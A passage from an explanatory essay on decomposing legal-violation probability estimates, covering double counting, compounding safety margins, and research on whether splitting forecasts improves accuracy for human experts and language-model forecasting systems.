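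This can change a decision. Suppose another shipment has a 0.4 chance of containing solvent and a 0.4 chance that the rule covers it if so. The violation probability is 0.16, below the manager's 20% cut-off. Raising that result by a fifth gives 0.19, which is still below the cut-off. Raising each figure by a fifth gives 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, so the agent refuses a shipment that the intended margin would have allowed. The manager may also have chosen 20% to be careful, which would make the cut-off a third margin.

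Adding the same margin to every probability can make the overall estimate less cautious. If the agent raises its estimate of the chance that an exemption applies from 0.25 to 0.30, the transfer looks more lawful. And when a padded estimate turns out to be too high, an evaluator can't tell whether the agent misjudged the case or added too much caution.

### One element entered as both fact and law

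A mixed question can easily be counted twice because one person may see it as a question of fact and another as a question of law. Suppose the distributor's database has a field for the chance that drums contain "hazardous waste", and the entry for the original drums is 0.30. Whoever filled it in multiplied the 0.6 chance of solvent by the 0.5 chance that the law treats the solvent as waste. The agent takes the 0.30 as a purely factual probability and multiplies it by its own 0.5 for the meaning of "waste". It gets 0.15 and approves the transfer, although the correct probability is 0.30.

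The same double counting can happen with the leak notice. Comparing the uncertain delay with the uncertain limit gave a 0.34 chance that the notice would be too late. If the agent enters this as the factual probability that the notice will be late, the only legal question left is whether the law forbids late notices, and it plainly does. But an agent that has just read a dozen cases on "promptly" may enter 0.34 again as the interpretive probability and multiply the two to get 0.12.

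The opposite mistake is to leave the doubt out. If the fact-finder reports only that the delay will be 11 days, and the lawyer reports only that the rule applies to leaks, nobody has estimated how likely 11 days is to count as prompt. Exactly one person should be responsible for that estimate.

### Checks for an agent or reviewer

The simplest check is to write each probability as a fraction and say what it counts. In a correct chain, the cases on the bottom of each fraction are the same cases as those on the top of the one before. For the reported incidents,

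50/100 × 10/50 = 10/100

In 50/100 × 10/50, the 50 violations cancel, leaving the fraction of all reports that were pursued. In the faulty version, 50/100 × 10/100, they don't cancel. When a figure comes from judgment rather than records, the agent can describe the probability in words, such as "the chance that the rule covers the transfer, assuming the drums contain used solvent". It should also note which cases dropped out before the counting began, including those that settled and incidents nobody reported.

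A reviewer can also stipulate the facts and ask the legal question again. She should do this in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention the faded labels, so that doubt about the contents can't influence the new answer. She tells the agent that a laboratory has found used solvent and that both sides accept the result. If the interpretive probability changes from 0.40 to 0.57, the first figure probably included doubt about proof, though it may instead have left out a real connection between the contents and the law. The agent should use the new figure in either case. For a mixed question, such as whether a notice will be late, she should stipulate only the length of the delay.

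The same method works for enforcement. The reviewer stipulates an undisputed violation, then asks how likely inspectors are to act on it.

To keep caution from compounding, everyone should give their best estimate, and the manager should add one safety margin at the end, preferably in the cut-off.

Senger's advice to compare the recomposed estimate with an earlier holistic one can also help here. If they differ, dividing the recomposed estimate by the holistic one sometimes reveals the cause. In the "hazardous waste" example, a recomposed estimate of 0.15 and a holistic estimate of 0.30 give a ratio of 0.5, which matches the probability that the agent entered twice. A ratio of 1.44 would suggest two margins of a fifth each. The agent can then replace each figure, one at a time, with its answer to the stipulated question to see which replacement makes the two estimates agree.

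A gap between the holistic estimate and the calculated one doesn't prove that the agent counted a doubt twice. Most of Irvine's participants averaged probabilities instead of multiplying them, so a holistic estimate can be too high even when the calculation is sound. The two estimates can also agree because both contain the same mistake.

The fraction check and the advice to add caution once follow from the arithmetic, but an agent may still apply them badly. Using stipulated facts and tracing gaps are reasoned proposals that haven't been proven to catch double counting. The evidence on tried and settled cases supports being careful with win rates, but it doesn't test any of these checks. A developer could test the checks by adding double counts to some estimates in a large set, then measuring how many the agent finds and how many sound estimates it wrongly changes.

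## Whether splitting a forecast helps human forecasters

Comparing a recomposed estimate with a holistic one can expose a mistake, but it doesn't show which is usually closer to the truth. A lawyer advising on the drums could give one probability that the transfer is illegal, or she could estimate the chance that they contain solvent and the chance that the rule covers it, then multiply the two. Both methods would give the same number if her judgments were perfectly consistent. Few people are that consistent, so psychologists have run experiments to test which method is more accurate.

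Many of the experiments asked people to estimate a quantity, such as how much tobacco the United States grows, and others asked for a range that would probably contain the quantity. Only a few made the comparison that matters for a legality estimate, between the probability people gave for a yes-or-no event and one calculated from its parts.

### Estimating quantities

*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, 1975) reports an early experiment in which 151 business students were given questions with known answers. For one question, half the students directly estimated how many pounds of tobacco the country produced in 1969. The other half estimated components such as the population, the percentage who smoked, the number of cigarettes each smoker smoked per day, and the number of cigarettes in a pound of tobacco, and the researchers combined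 these estimates. In the first of three groups, the typical direct answer was wrong by a factor of 103, and the typical split answer by a factor of 2.1.

Across the three groups, the split version did significantly better in nine of the 13 comparisons and slightly worse in one. Splitting helped most on the questions students found hardest.

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting works only under certain conditions. They gave 10 problems to 280 people and measured each error as a ratio, so that an answer twice or half the correct figure scores 2. These are some of the results:

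| Quantity | Correct answer | Average error, direct | Average error, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting reduced the error on five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions, but only three of those reductions were statistically significant. It increased the error on three of the four problems with small answers. Splitting worked badly on the immigration question because the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. One part was the US population, which people typically got wrong by a factor of about two.

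MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting is less useful than researchers had thought. It helps with large, unfamiliar numbers if the parts are easier to estimate and the estimates aren't all too high or all too low.

The results on quantities are weak evidence for splitting a legality estimate, because a violation probability of 0.30 isn't a large, unfamiliar number. People can be wrong about tobacco by a factor of a hundred without noticing, but a lawyer who says 60% when the right figure is 30% is wrong only by a factor of two. Very small sanction probabilities may be a better match for those results. MacGregor and Armstrong mention the 1-in-100-million chance of dying of botulism as an example of an extremely small number, but they didn't test any such numbers.

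They also asked people how likely each answer was to be within 10% of the truth. People who answered directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9% were. People who used the split version expected 32.6% to be that close, and 9.0% were. The gap was about 24 points with the split version, compared with 28 for direct answers, because people were less confident, not because more of their answers were close.

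### Giving ranges

In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for a spread of possible values for each quantity instead of a single figure. For example, someone might name a value and be 99% sure that the true number was below it. Some people estimated the whole quantity directly, some estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, and others chose the parts themselves.

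Splitting had no significant effect on accuracy or calibration, whoever chose the parts, but it did reverse the direction of the errors. People who answered directly tended to guess too low, and the truth was often above the value they had thought it was 99% likely to fall below. People who split tended to guess too high, and the truth was often below the value they had thought it was 99% likely to exceed. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, the people who split said the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Their answers were no better, so a forecaster's feeling that a split has made a problem manageable isn't good evidence that it has made the answer more accurate.

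A study by Hora, Dodd and Hora, published the same year, found that people were better calibrated when they split their estimates. MacGregor and Armstrong add that the split estimates in that study were more accurate for three quantities with at least eight digits. The size of the numbers may partly explain why the two studies disagree. But neither study had people estimate the probability of a single event, so resolving the disagreement wouldn't show whether the lawyer should split her estimate for the drums.

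### Forecasting yes-or-no events

The closest test is *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* by Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988). Thirty-six people without training in forecasting judged the probabilities of real-world events, including compound events, in which more than one thing had to happen. They also gave the probability of one part of a compound event and the conditional probability of another, and the researchers multiplied these to get a recomposed forecast.

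The recomposed forecasts were no better calibrated than the holistic ones, and no better at separating the events that happened from those that didn't. People forecast compound events directly about as well as they forecast simple ones, which removes much of the reason for splitting.

The sample of 36 people was small, and finding no improvement doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. But the result is evidence against assuming that splitting must help. Wright and colleagues also found that people whose probabilities were consistent with one another weren't reliably better forecasters, so an agent's three figures could follow every rule of probability and still be far from the truth.

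*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996) reports a more encouraging result from another pair of experiments. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions and gave a probability for each answer, sometimes directly and sometimes by way of a related event. The second method uses the law of total probability, as the agent did when it worked through used solvent, unopened solvent and harmless contents separately and added the results.

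The calculated probabilities were more accurate than the direct ones on a scoring rule similar to the Brier score. They were also more reliable, in that they changed less when students answered the questionnaire again. The paper's explanation is that the calculation evens out random errors and makes extreme probabilities less common.

This differs from multiplying a factual probability by an interpretive one, so the experiments offer some support for using scenarios but little for long chains of steps that must all succeed.

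A review by Lawrence and colleagues (2006), quoted in an essay by niplav (2024), found surprisingly little research from the previous 25 years on splitting forecasts. Few studies had compared split forecasts with those of a control group, but two that did so reported an improvement. In one, people extending a series of figures into the future judged the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random variation separately. In the other, several special events had disturbed the series at once, and people judged the effect of each one separately. As niplav points out, neither task is much like multiplying probabilities.

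Lawrence and colleagues wrote that many proposals for splitting forecasts rested on "an act of faith" or on the audit trail that splitting leaves. The audit trail is a good reason for the distributor to split its estimate. Even if splitting doesn't improve the 0.30, it lets the manager see that testing the drums could change it.

Newer trials are hard to find. In a discussion of an earlier version of the essay *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, its author said a quick search had found nothing worthwhile after 2006. A commenter noted that breaking questions into parts is one of the "commandments" of superforecasting, advice drawn from Philip Tetlock's research on unusually accurate forecasters. After checking, the commenter thought nobody had tested the commandments in a randomized trial.

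### When splitting cancels errors and when it adds them

Andradòttir and Bier (1998) observe in *An analysis of decomposition for subjective estimation in decision analysis* that analysts often split an estimate because they assume this is better than asking for it directly. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer assume that a person's stated probabilities contain random error, much as repeated readings from a bathroom scale differ slightly. They calculate how much error the combined figure will contain, given the errors in its parts, and compare this with the error in a direct estimate.

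The standard formula for the error in a product shows how this can go either way. Suppose a lawyer's estimates of two probabilities, p and q, scatter around the correct values with standard deviations s and t, and the errors are unrelated. The standard deviation of their product is

√(p²t² + q²s² + s²t²)

For the drums, p is 0.6 and q is 0.5. If each estimate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their product has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Splitting is therefore more accurate than a direct estimate that is typically off by 5 points, but less accurate than one that is typically off by 3.

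Suppose a claim has three elements, each with a probability of 0.9, and the lawyer's estimates are again off by 5 points. The error in the product has a standard deviation of 7.0 points, which is larger than the error in any single estimate. The errors build up because multiplying by 0.9 removes only a tenth of an error in the other figure, whereas multiplying by 0.5 removes half. A lawyer may therefore make her estimate less accurate by giving a separate, uncertain probability to each of several elements that hardly anyone disputes.

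Errors in the individual estimates have less effect when forecasters average over scenarios. Suppose the drums contain solvent that is equally likely to be used or unopened, and the rule covers used solvent with probability 0.8 and unopened solvent with probability 0.2. The combined probability is 0.5. If all three estimates are off by 5 points, the combined probability is off by about 4.7 points. If good records establish the chance of each kind of solvent exactly, the error falls to 3.5 points, because mistakes about the two kinds will often partly cancel.

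Each added scenario requires more estimates, so adding scenarios eventually stops improving the result. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how the number of scenarios affects the precision of a forecast. A new scenario is worthwhile for the agent if it separates cases that the law treats differently, or if better evidence is available about it.

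These calculations cover only random errors. They don't help a lawyer who consistently puts every probability too low.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some critics think chained forecasts have this fault. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named it the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists the steps that must happen before an event can occur, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number. The essay by niplav mentions Yudkowsky and two other critics who argue that this method reliably underestimates the chance of an event.

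In a well-known example from August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplied together comes to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method has a clear weakness.

The trouble is that each probability should assume that the candidate has survived all the earlier stages. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance of surviving each of six stages, and an 80% chance that he is weak, with a 40% chance at each. (These figures are invented.) Before the race starts, his chance of surviving any particular stage looks like 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50%. Multiplying six of these gives 1.6%, but his chance of surviving all six is

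0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 11%

That is about seven times as high. A candidate who has survived five stages is almost certainly strong, so his chance of surviving the sixth is 87% rather than 50%. A forecaster will easily miss this if she estimates each stage from what she knows today, without assuming that the candidate has passed the earlier stages.

Two other habits lower chained forecasts. Forecasters give cautiously low probabilities to steps that are almost certain, and they may list only one route to the event when there are several.

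People who chain forecasts can point out that the formula is correct and that critics are objecting to the numbers people put into it. A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* argued that splitting is the only rational way to forecast the winner of the soccer World Cup, since a team has to get through a series of games. The commenter thought the record of sports betting strongly supports splitting, but gave no figures.

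Sports are an especially favorable case for splitting a forecast. Teams play often, every game has a clear result, and bettors lose money if they forget that a team good enough to reach the final is probably good enough to win it. Lawyers seldom have a comparable record of results for the separate parts of a legal question.

There is also good evidence that people who don't multiply make the opposite mistake. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) showed people sets of three spinners, like those in a board game, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. If each spinner is half black, for example, the answer is 12.5%. The correct answers for the 12 sets averaged about 5%.

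The chance that all three arrows stop in the black can't be higher than the chance that the least likely one does. Only 22% of people respected this limit for all 12 sets. About 27% broke it at least 10 times, and their estimates averaged 34%. The 45% who broke it no more than twice did much better, and their estimates averaged about 7%, but even they put the smallest probabilities at least five times too high. Describing the spinners as a lottery with a $100 prize, or replacing them with plain numbers, made no consistent difference.

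When people judged the spinners one at a time, their estimates were fairly accurate, though they tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. Most would have come much closer to the correct combined probability if they had multiplied their own figures. This is a clear success for splitting and fits Irvine's finding that most lay people average the probabilities of the elements of a legal claim instead of multiplying them. However, the spinners were independent and their probabilities were visible, which isn't true of the elements a lawyer has to assess.

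Holistic estimates of several conditions may therefore be too high and chained estimates too low. For a legality estimate, underestimating is more dangerous because it makes a probable violation look safe. The risk of underestimating is small for a chain of two well-defined steps, as with the drums, and grows with each element the agent adds.

People don't always follow Senger's advice to find out why two estimates disagree. MacGregor and Armstrong report that when MacGregor and Lichtenstein had people reconcile two estimates of the same quantity in 1991, the revised figure generally fell between them. Choosing a figure in between is harmless if both estimates contain random errors, but not if the forecaster counted a doubt twice in one of them.

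### How a list can raise the answer

Splitting an event into the different ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, can raise the probability people assign to it. For example, a lawyer may give a higher probability that the shipment breaks a rule if the manager first lists the possibilities, such as the waste rule, the transport papers, the labels and the storage limits. The list reminds the lawyer of problems she might have forgotten and makes each one easier to imagine.

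Fox and Birke (2002), in *Forecasting Trial Outcomes*, ran six studies with attorneys on injury, child custody and antitrust cases. They found strong evidence that attorneys give higher probabilities to outcomes described in more detail. The level of detail also affected their advice. Spelling out the ways a client could win made the client more likely to turn down a settlement, and spelling out the ways to lose made the client more likely to accept it.

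Listing different ways to break the law tends to raise the estimated probability that the conduct is illegal, while listing conditions that must all hold for it to be illegal tends to lower that estimate. Someone who wants a particular answer could choose the list that produces it without stating anything false. A reviewer should therefore check how the agent divided the question as well as its numbers.

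*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* reports that people drift toward giving every listed possibility the same probability, so the number of categories can affect the result. If the agent asks a warehouse worker whether the drums hold solvent or something harmless, the worker's answers will tend toward 50% each. If it asks about five kinds of solvent and "something harmless", the probability of "something harmless" will tend toward one in six. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but experts in decision analysis showed it too.

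Unpacking an event can give a forecaster good reason to change an estimate. For example, a lawyer who forgot about the transport papers should raise her estimate when someone mentions them. The evidence of bias is that people can give an event a different probability when its description changes but its meaning stays the same.

### Whether extra effort explains the gains

A commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* objected that splitting a forecast makes people think about it for longer, so they might have done just as well with a direct question and more time. This objection applies to almost every positive result.

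In the experiments on quantities, people who split the problem may have done better partly because they put in more effort. MacGregor and Armstrong gave people in the split condition half as many problems because of time limits, so those people probably spent longer on each one. In the 1975 study, few of the students who answered directly wrote down any calculations, which suggests that many guessed.

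Armstrong and colleagues told the students in their third group to use the full 15 minutes, whichever version they had. In that group, the typical direct answer about tobacco was off by a factor of 9.0 and the typical split answer by a factor of 5.7. In the first group, the factors were 103 and 2.1. One would expect the third group's gap to be much smaller, as it was, if effort explained much of the benefit of splitting. But the third group also answered more questions, in a different order and with slightly different wording, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of effort.

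Effort can't fully explain the results, because splitting made some answers worse. According to the review by Lawrence and colleagues, splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar or more complex than the whole question, or when people get tired of answering. Another commenter suggested that an imposed split might also leave forecasters less time for the parts they would have chosen themselves.

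People may do worse when they devise their own split than when they are given one. This matters for an agent that has to decide how to divide a question, but the evidence is thin. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students devise their own splits for two problems and gave 11 others ready-made ones. The students who devised their own did worse on both problems, though the differences weren't significant. Henrion and colleagues found no difference between the two approaches.

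A fair test would give forecasters the same amount of time whether or not they split the question. The essay by niplav proposes a test in which forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question and are randomly assigned to split it or not. Four people could make 70 forecasts in about six hours. That would be enough to reveal a large difference, but the test could easily miss a modest one.

Someone who only wants a better forecast may care less about whether effort causes the improvement, but the cause affects how to get it. If time explains the improvement, the manager should give her lawyer another half hour and not insist on a formula. A reader of *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a retitled version of the same essay, commented that the general answer has to be "it depends", which is probably right. Splitting is plainly useful for calculating the mass of the Earth, but every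 split ends in parts that somebody has to judge directly.

### How well lawyers predict results

Splitting a forecast would add little if lawyers' holistic forecasts were already excellent. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) tested such forecasts on real cases. They asked American lawyers with a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months to state the minimum result that would count as a win and the probability of achieving at least that result. They later compared the predictions of 481 lawyers from 44 states with the outcomes.

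On average the lawyers gave themselves a 64% chance of reaching their goal, and 57% of them reached it. The average error is modest because two larger errors partly cancel. The 65 lawyers who gave probabilities of 45% or less averaged about 27%, yet close to 48% of them succeeded. Lawyers who were 86% to 100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UC Irvine's *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Those who gave figures between 46% and 65% were fairly well calibrated.

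Very confident lawyers therefore succeeded more often than pessimistic ones, but their success rates differed much less than their forecasts did. An agent that consults lawyers could correct for this by moving extreme probabilities toward the middle, if it had similar records for the kind of question it was asking.

Lawyers with more than 10 years of practice were no better calibrated than the others. They put their chance of success at 63% on average and succeeded 55% of the time, compared with 65% and 57% for the less experienced lawyers. Women were slightly better calibrated than men. An earlier Dutch study of criminal lawyers found that specialists were better calibrated than generalists, which suggests that experience with a particular kind of case may help calibration more than years in practice.

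Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, in which 212 of the lawyers had to think of reasons they might not reach their goal before giving a probability. These lawyers' average estimate was 64.3%, the same as the other lawyers', and the confident ones were just as overconfident. Eighteen of the 212 wouldn't give any reasons. The remedy did seem to help lawyers with very low estimates, who were less pessimistic than similar lawyers in the other group. LexBlog's advice to consider the evidence against one's own side first is similar, so it may not do much on its own.

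Lawyers may fail to learn partly because they misremember what they set out to achieve. When asked afterwards, 66% said they had reached their goal, but only 57% had. Two-thirds of those who had fallen short were pleased with the result. A lawyer who checked her forecasts from memory would conclude that she was well calibrated, so anyone scoring forecasts needs the written originals.

These results don't directly show how far off a lawyer's estimate of a violation probability would be. The lawyers were forecasting their own success, which they could influence and had reasons to exaggerate, and 59% of the cases settled. The results also exclude 378 of the 859 lawyers who completed the first interview, mostly because of trial delays. A lawyer giving neutral advice about a planned shipment has less at stake, and might be better calibrated or biased in another direction.

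Settlement records seem to show even worse judgment. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions, describes a study in which 61% of plaintiffs who turned down an offer and went to trial received less than the offer, by an average of $43,100. Only 24% of defendants would have done better to settle, but their average loss was $1,140,000.

However, a high rate of regret doesn't by itself prove that the forecasts were poor. Suppose a plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning $100,000 and the defendant offers $35,000. Ignoring costs, a trial is worth $40,000 to her on average, so she would be right to refuse, but she would still end up with less than the offer 60% of the time.

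Predicting how a court will rule on a legal issue is closer to estimating an interpretive probability. In *Do Lawyers Know Uncertainty when They See It?*, Belitz, Engert and Michl gave four cases to 215 law students. The students' probabilities varied widely and depended strongly on how they would have decided the case themselves. Belitz and colleagues argue that this dependence, which psychologists often treat as a bias, can be reasonable, because someone who doesn't know exactly what the law requires can treat her own reading as evidence of how a judge will read it.

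A lawyer's own reading of the law is evidence, but it is only one person's reading. If she thinks the waste rule plainly covers used solvent, she should ask how many competent colleagues disagree before she puts the probability at 90%. Splitting the estimate wouldn't stop her from relying too heavily on her own reading, because that reading would dominate the interpretive probability just as it had dominated the overall estimate.

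### Testing the split on legal questions

None of these studies of lawyers and law students compared recomposed and holistic estimates of the same legal question with a court's later decision. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked only for a holistic probability. Fox and Birke came closest with their studies of attorneys. They showed that the description of an outcome changes its judged probability, but they did not establish which description leads to better forecasts. Irvine collected both kinds of estimate from lay people, but her cases were invented, so there was no true outcome to score the estimates against.

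Appeals would suit the missing test because the facts are mostly settled, the court decides within a predictable time, and its opinion often rules on each issue separately. Researchers could give two groups of lawyers the same briefs and an hour each. One group would estimate the probability of the overall result, and the other would estimate a probability for each issue, assuming the court reached it. Researchers could then compare Brier scores for the overall result to see which group did better. They could also use the separate rulings to see which issues the second group misjudged, except for issues the court never reached because it decided the case on another one.

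## Whether splitting a forecast helps language models

Language models are much quicker to test than lawyers because a model can answer hundreds of questions in a day. In several recent experiments, models split forecasts about events such as elections, share prices and basketball games. Most of these experiments did not involve multiplying the probabilities of the parts, so they are only indirect evidence about whether doing so improves a legality estimate.

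### Subquestions as extra information

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company FutureSearch that writes forecasting questions and later finds the answers. The system produced 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025, such as whether US regulators would approve a particular eye drug by the end of the year.

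One test of splitting used 500 of these questions, chosen at random. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each one. GPT-5 researched and forecast each subquestion without being given the main question, and Gemini 3 Pro then made the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without the subquestions to 0.132 with them.

That gain is modest and could be due to chance. When Bosse and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 500 questions, the subquestion forecasts did better in 94.4% of the samples. They call the improvement significant in their abstract, but the usual standard is 97.5% when a change could have gone either way.

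In this experiment, Gemini received the subquestion forecasts alongside the other research, with an instruction to use them if they helped but to "be careful not to anchor to them too much". It then made its own overall forecast without multiplying the subquestion probabilities. The result therefore supports giving a model estimates of the parts, but doesn't show that their product is a good forecast.

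The method also added a lot of research. GPT-5 investigated several more questions for every forecast, two days after the original research, when more news was available. Bosse and colleagues present the experiment as a test of whether extra effort improves forecasts on their questions. As with the human studies, the forecasts might have improved just as much if the model had spent that effort on the main question.

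A breakdown of the scores shows where the gain came from:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Refinement measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened, so it was the same for both methods. With subquestions, the probabilities matched the observed frequencies better (calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008) but separated the two kinds of event slightly less well (refinement fell from 0.091 to 0.083).

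On the full set of questions, the models' average forecasts were between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. If the subquestions helped mainly by lowering forecasts that were too high, a developer could get much the same gain with less work by lowering every forecast based on the model's past record.

Of the 1,499 questions, 150 were about court cases and investigations and 337 were about regulatory and policy actions, so about a third concerned law in some way. A random sample of 500 would contain about 160 of them, but the results give only one overall score for the subquestion method. Most of the sample questions on these topics also ask whether an institution will do something by a certain date, such as whether the Supreme Court will combine two petitions by December 31. Bosse and colleagues noticed that plans announced by large institutions almost never happen within three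 months. This pattern would help a model answer the deadline questions, but not a question of interpretation such as whether "waste" covers used solvent.

### Asking for a split in the prompt

A much cheaper approach is to tell the model to split the question as it answers. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested dozens of prompts on 100 questions that resolved in December 2024. They compared each prompt with a plain request for a probability. These are some of the results from their main analysis, where a positive number means the forecasts got worse:

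| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | No |
| Event Decomposition | +0.007 | No |
| Fermi Estimate | +0.008 | No |
| Conditional Odds-Ratio | +0.023 | Yes |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | Yes |

The Conditional Odds-Ratio prompt, which experienced human forecasters wrote for an earlier project, is the most instructive. The model first gives odds for the event. It then generates two or three related statements, gives new odds for the event assuming each statement is true, and gives final odds.

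This prompt resembles the law of total probability but leaves out most of the calculation, because the model never estimates how likely each statement is or how likely the event would be if the statement were false. For the drums, it might estimate a 50% chance that the transfer is illegal if they contain solvent. Without the 60% chance of solvent, it can't get from there to the overall 30%. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all the prompts in that part of the study was about 42% to 45%. This may be because the models generated conditions that made the event likely, then partly treated them as true.

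The Bayesian Reasoning prompt told models to start with a prior probability and update it. Their forecasts were less accurate than with the plain request, and more extreme, at an average of 20 percentage points away from 50% compared with 13. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models may have been imitating Bayesian updating without doing the underlying reasoning.

These results are fairly weak evidence about a current legal agent. The models date from 2024 and answered without searching for information. Their average Brier scores were between 0.207 and 0.227, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to every question. Splitting a forecast can't help much when the model has little information about the question. An agent with purchase records and a legal database has more information, and it can use a program to multiply the probabilities.

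### Multiplying odds

A newer system, AuditForecast, does use arithmetic to produce the final number. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* as a set of steps that a language model must follow when forecasting. The model first looks for a quantitative method that gives a starting probability. It then identifies evidence that the method leaves out and gives each piece a multiplier, above 1 if the evidence makes the event more likely and below 1 if it makes the event less likely.

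The multipliers apply to odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

final odds = starting odds × multiplier 1 × multiplier 2 × …

final probability = final odds ÷ (1 + final odds)

Suppose past records suggest a 20% chance, or odds of 0.25, that inspectors will visit the broker this year. The agent then reads that the agency has hired more inspectors and judges that this doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

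Multiplying like this is right only if the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the event happens, learning one piece wouldn't change how likely we think another is. If the agent finds a second article about the same hiring and doubles the odds again, the probability rises to 50% without any new information. To avoid this double counting, AuditForecast has the model check that each piece of evidence isn't already part of the starting probability and that no two pieces share the same underlying cause.

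AuditForecast combines evidence about one event, so a multiplier can raise or lower the forecast. This differs from the chain rule, which combines the probabilities of conditions that must all hold.

Cao and colleagues tested the system on questions from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, and from FutureX, a collection of forecasting questions for AI agents. The comparison agent used the same language model and could also search the web, but weighed the evidence in prose before giving a probability. These are the Brier scores:

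| Questions | Model | Ordinary search agent | AuditForecast | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | GPT-5.4 | 0.134 | 0.123 | 0.149 |
| Polymarket | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.149 |
| Polymarket | Gemini-3-flash | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.162 |
| Kalshi | GPT-5.4 | 0.103 | 0.087 | 0.106 |
| Kalshi | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.128 | 0.107 | 0.106 |
| Kalshi | Gemini-3-flash | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.117 |
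| FutureX | GPT-5.4 | 0.127 | 0.092 | – |
| FutureX | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.122 | 0.121 | – |
| FutureX | Gemini-3-flash | 0.167 | 0.132 | – |

AuditForecast did better in all nine comparisons, although one difference was tiny. Extra searching doesn't explain this, and in that respect AuditForecast is better evidence for structured forecasting than the subquestion experiment is. In a separate test with GPT-5.4, AuditForecast made far fewer searches than the ordinary agent at medium and high reasoning effort. On 142 questions, it also beat three "deep research" agents, which search much more widely, at a lower cost per question.

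But much of the benefit seems to come from a good starting probability. On 369 questions about whether a value such as a share price would cross a threshold, the starting probability alone scored 0.0980, and the multipliers improved this only to 0.0938. For share prices, the model nearly always used a standard statistical distribution fitted to data on how much the price moves. Nothing comparable exists for how a court will read "waste". Inspection records might give a starting point for the enforcement probability, if they count only violations.

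Cao and colleagues also compared arithmetic with judgment more directly, by testing a version in which the model gathered the same kind of evidence but chose the final probability itself instead of multiplying. Its Brier score was 0.0815, compared with 0.0764 for the full system. Leaving out the check for overlap with the starting probability gave 0.0817, and leaving out the check for shared causes gave 0.0824. The full system scored best, but the test used only 37 events, so these differences could easily be chance.

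The multipliers were often too strong. Another language model, which knew what had happened since, reviewed those that GPT-5.4 had given for share prices. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction, that 66% were about the right size, and that multipliers were overstated much more often than understated. Overstated multipliers compound in the same way as safety margins. With starting odds of 0.25, three multipliers of 1.5 give a probability of 46%, but three multipliers of 2 give 67%.

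### Whether models know which parts matter

A model that splits a question has to choose the subquestions. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can predict which issues their own forecasts will depend on. It defines a crux as a subquestion that a model answers differently across separate attempts at the same forecast, and whose answer might have changed the conclusion.

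Researchers had a model forecast each of 59 college basketball games nine times, then compared the attempts in pairs to find the cruxes. The model had also named cruxes beforehand. It had read all the scouting reports behind the forecasts, so it wasn't short of information. To compare the two lists, the researchers grouped cruxes that meant the same thing and counted how many groups contained cruxes from both.

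Only 13.4% of the groups did. Assigning the cruxes to the two lists at random would have given 39.2%. On 15 questions about world events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% for random assignment. The model named its cruxes for these questions after seeing only the question, while the forecasts drew on web searches, which may explain part of that gap.

One Metaculus question was whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy. Beforehand, the model named the company's cash reserves as a crux. Reber and colleagues explain that the cash, however important, wouldn't be a crux if every attempt reached the same view of it, but a rival's recent bankruptcy would be one if the attempts disagreed about what it meant for Frontier.

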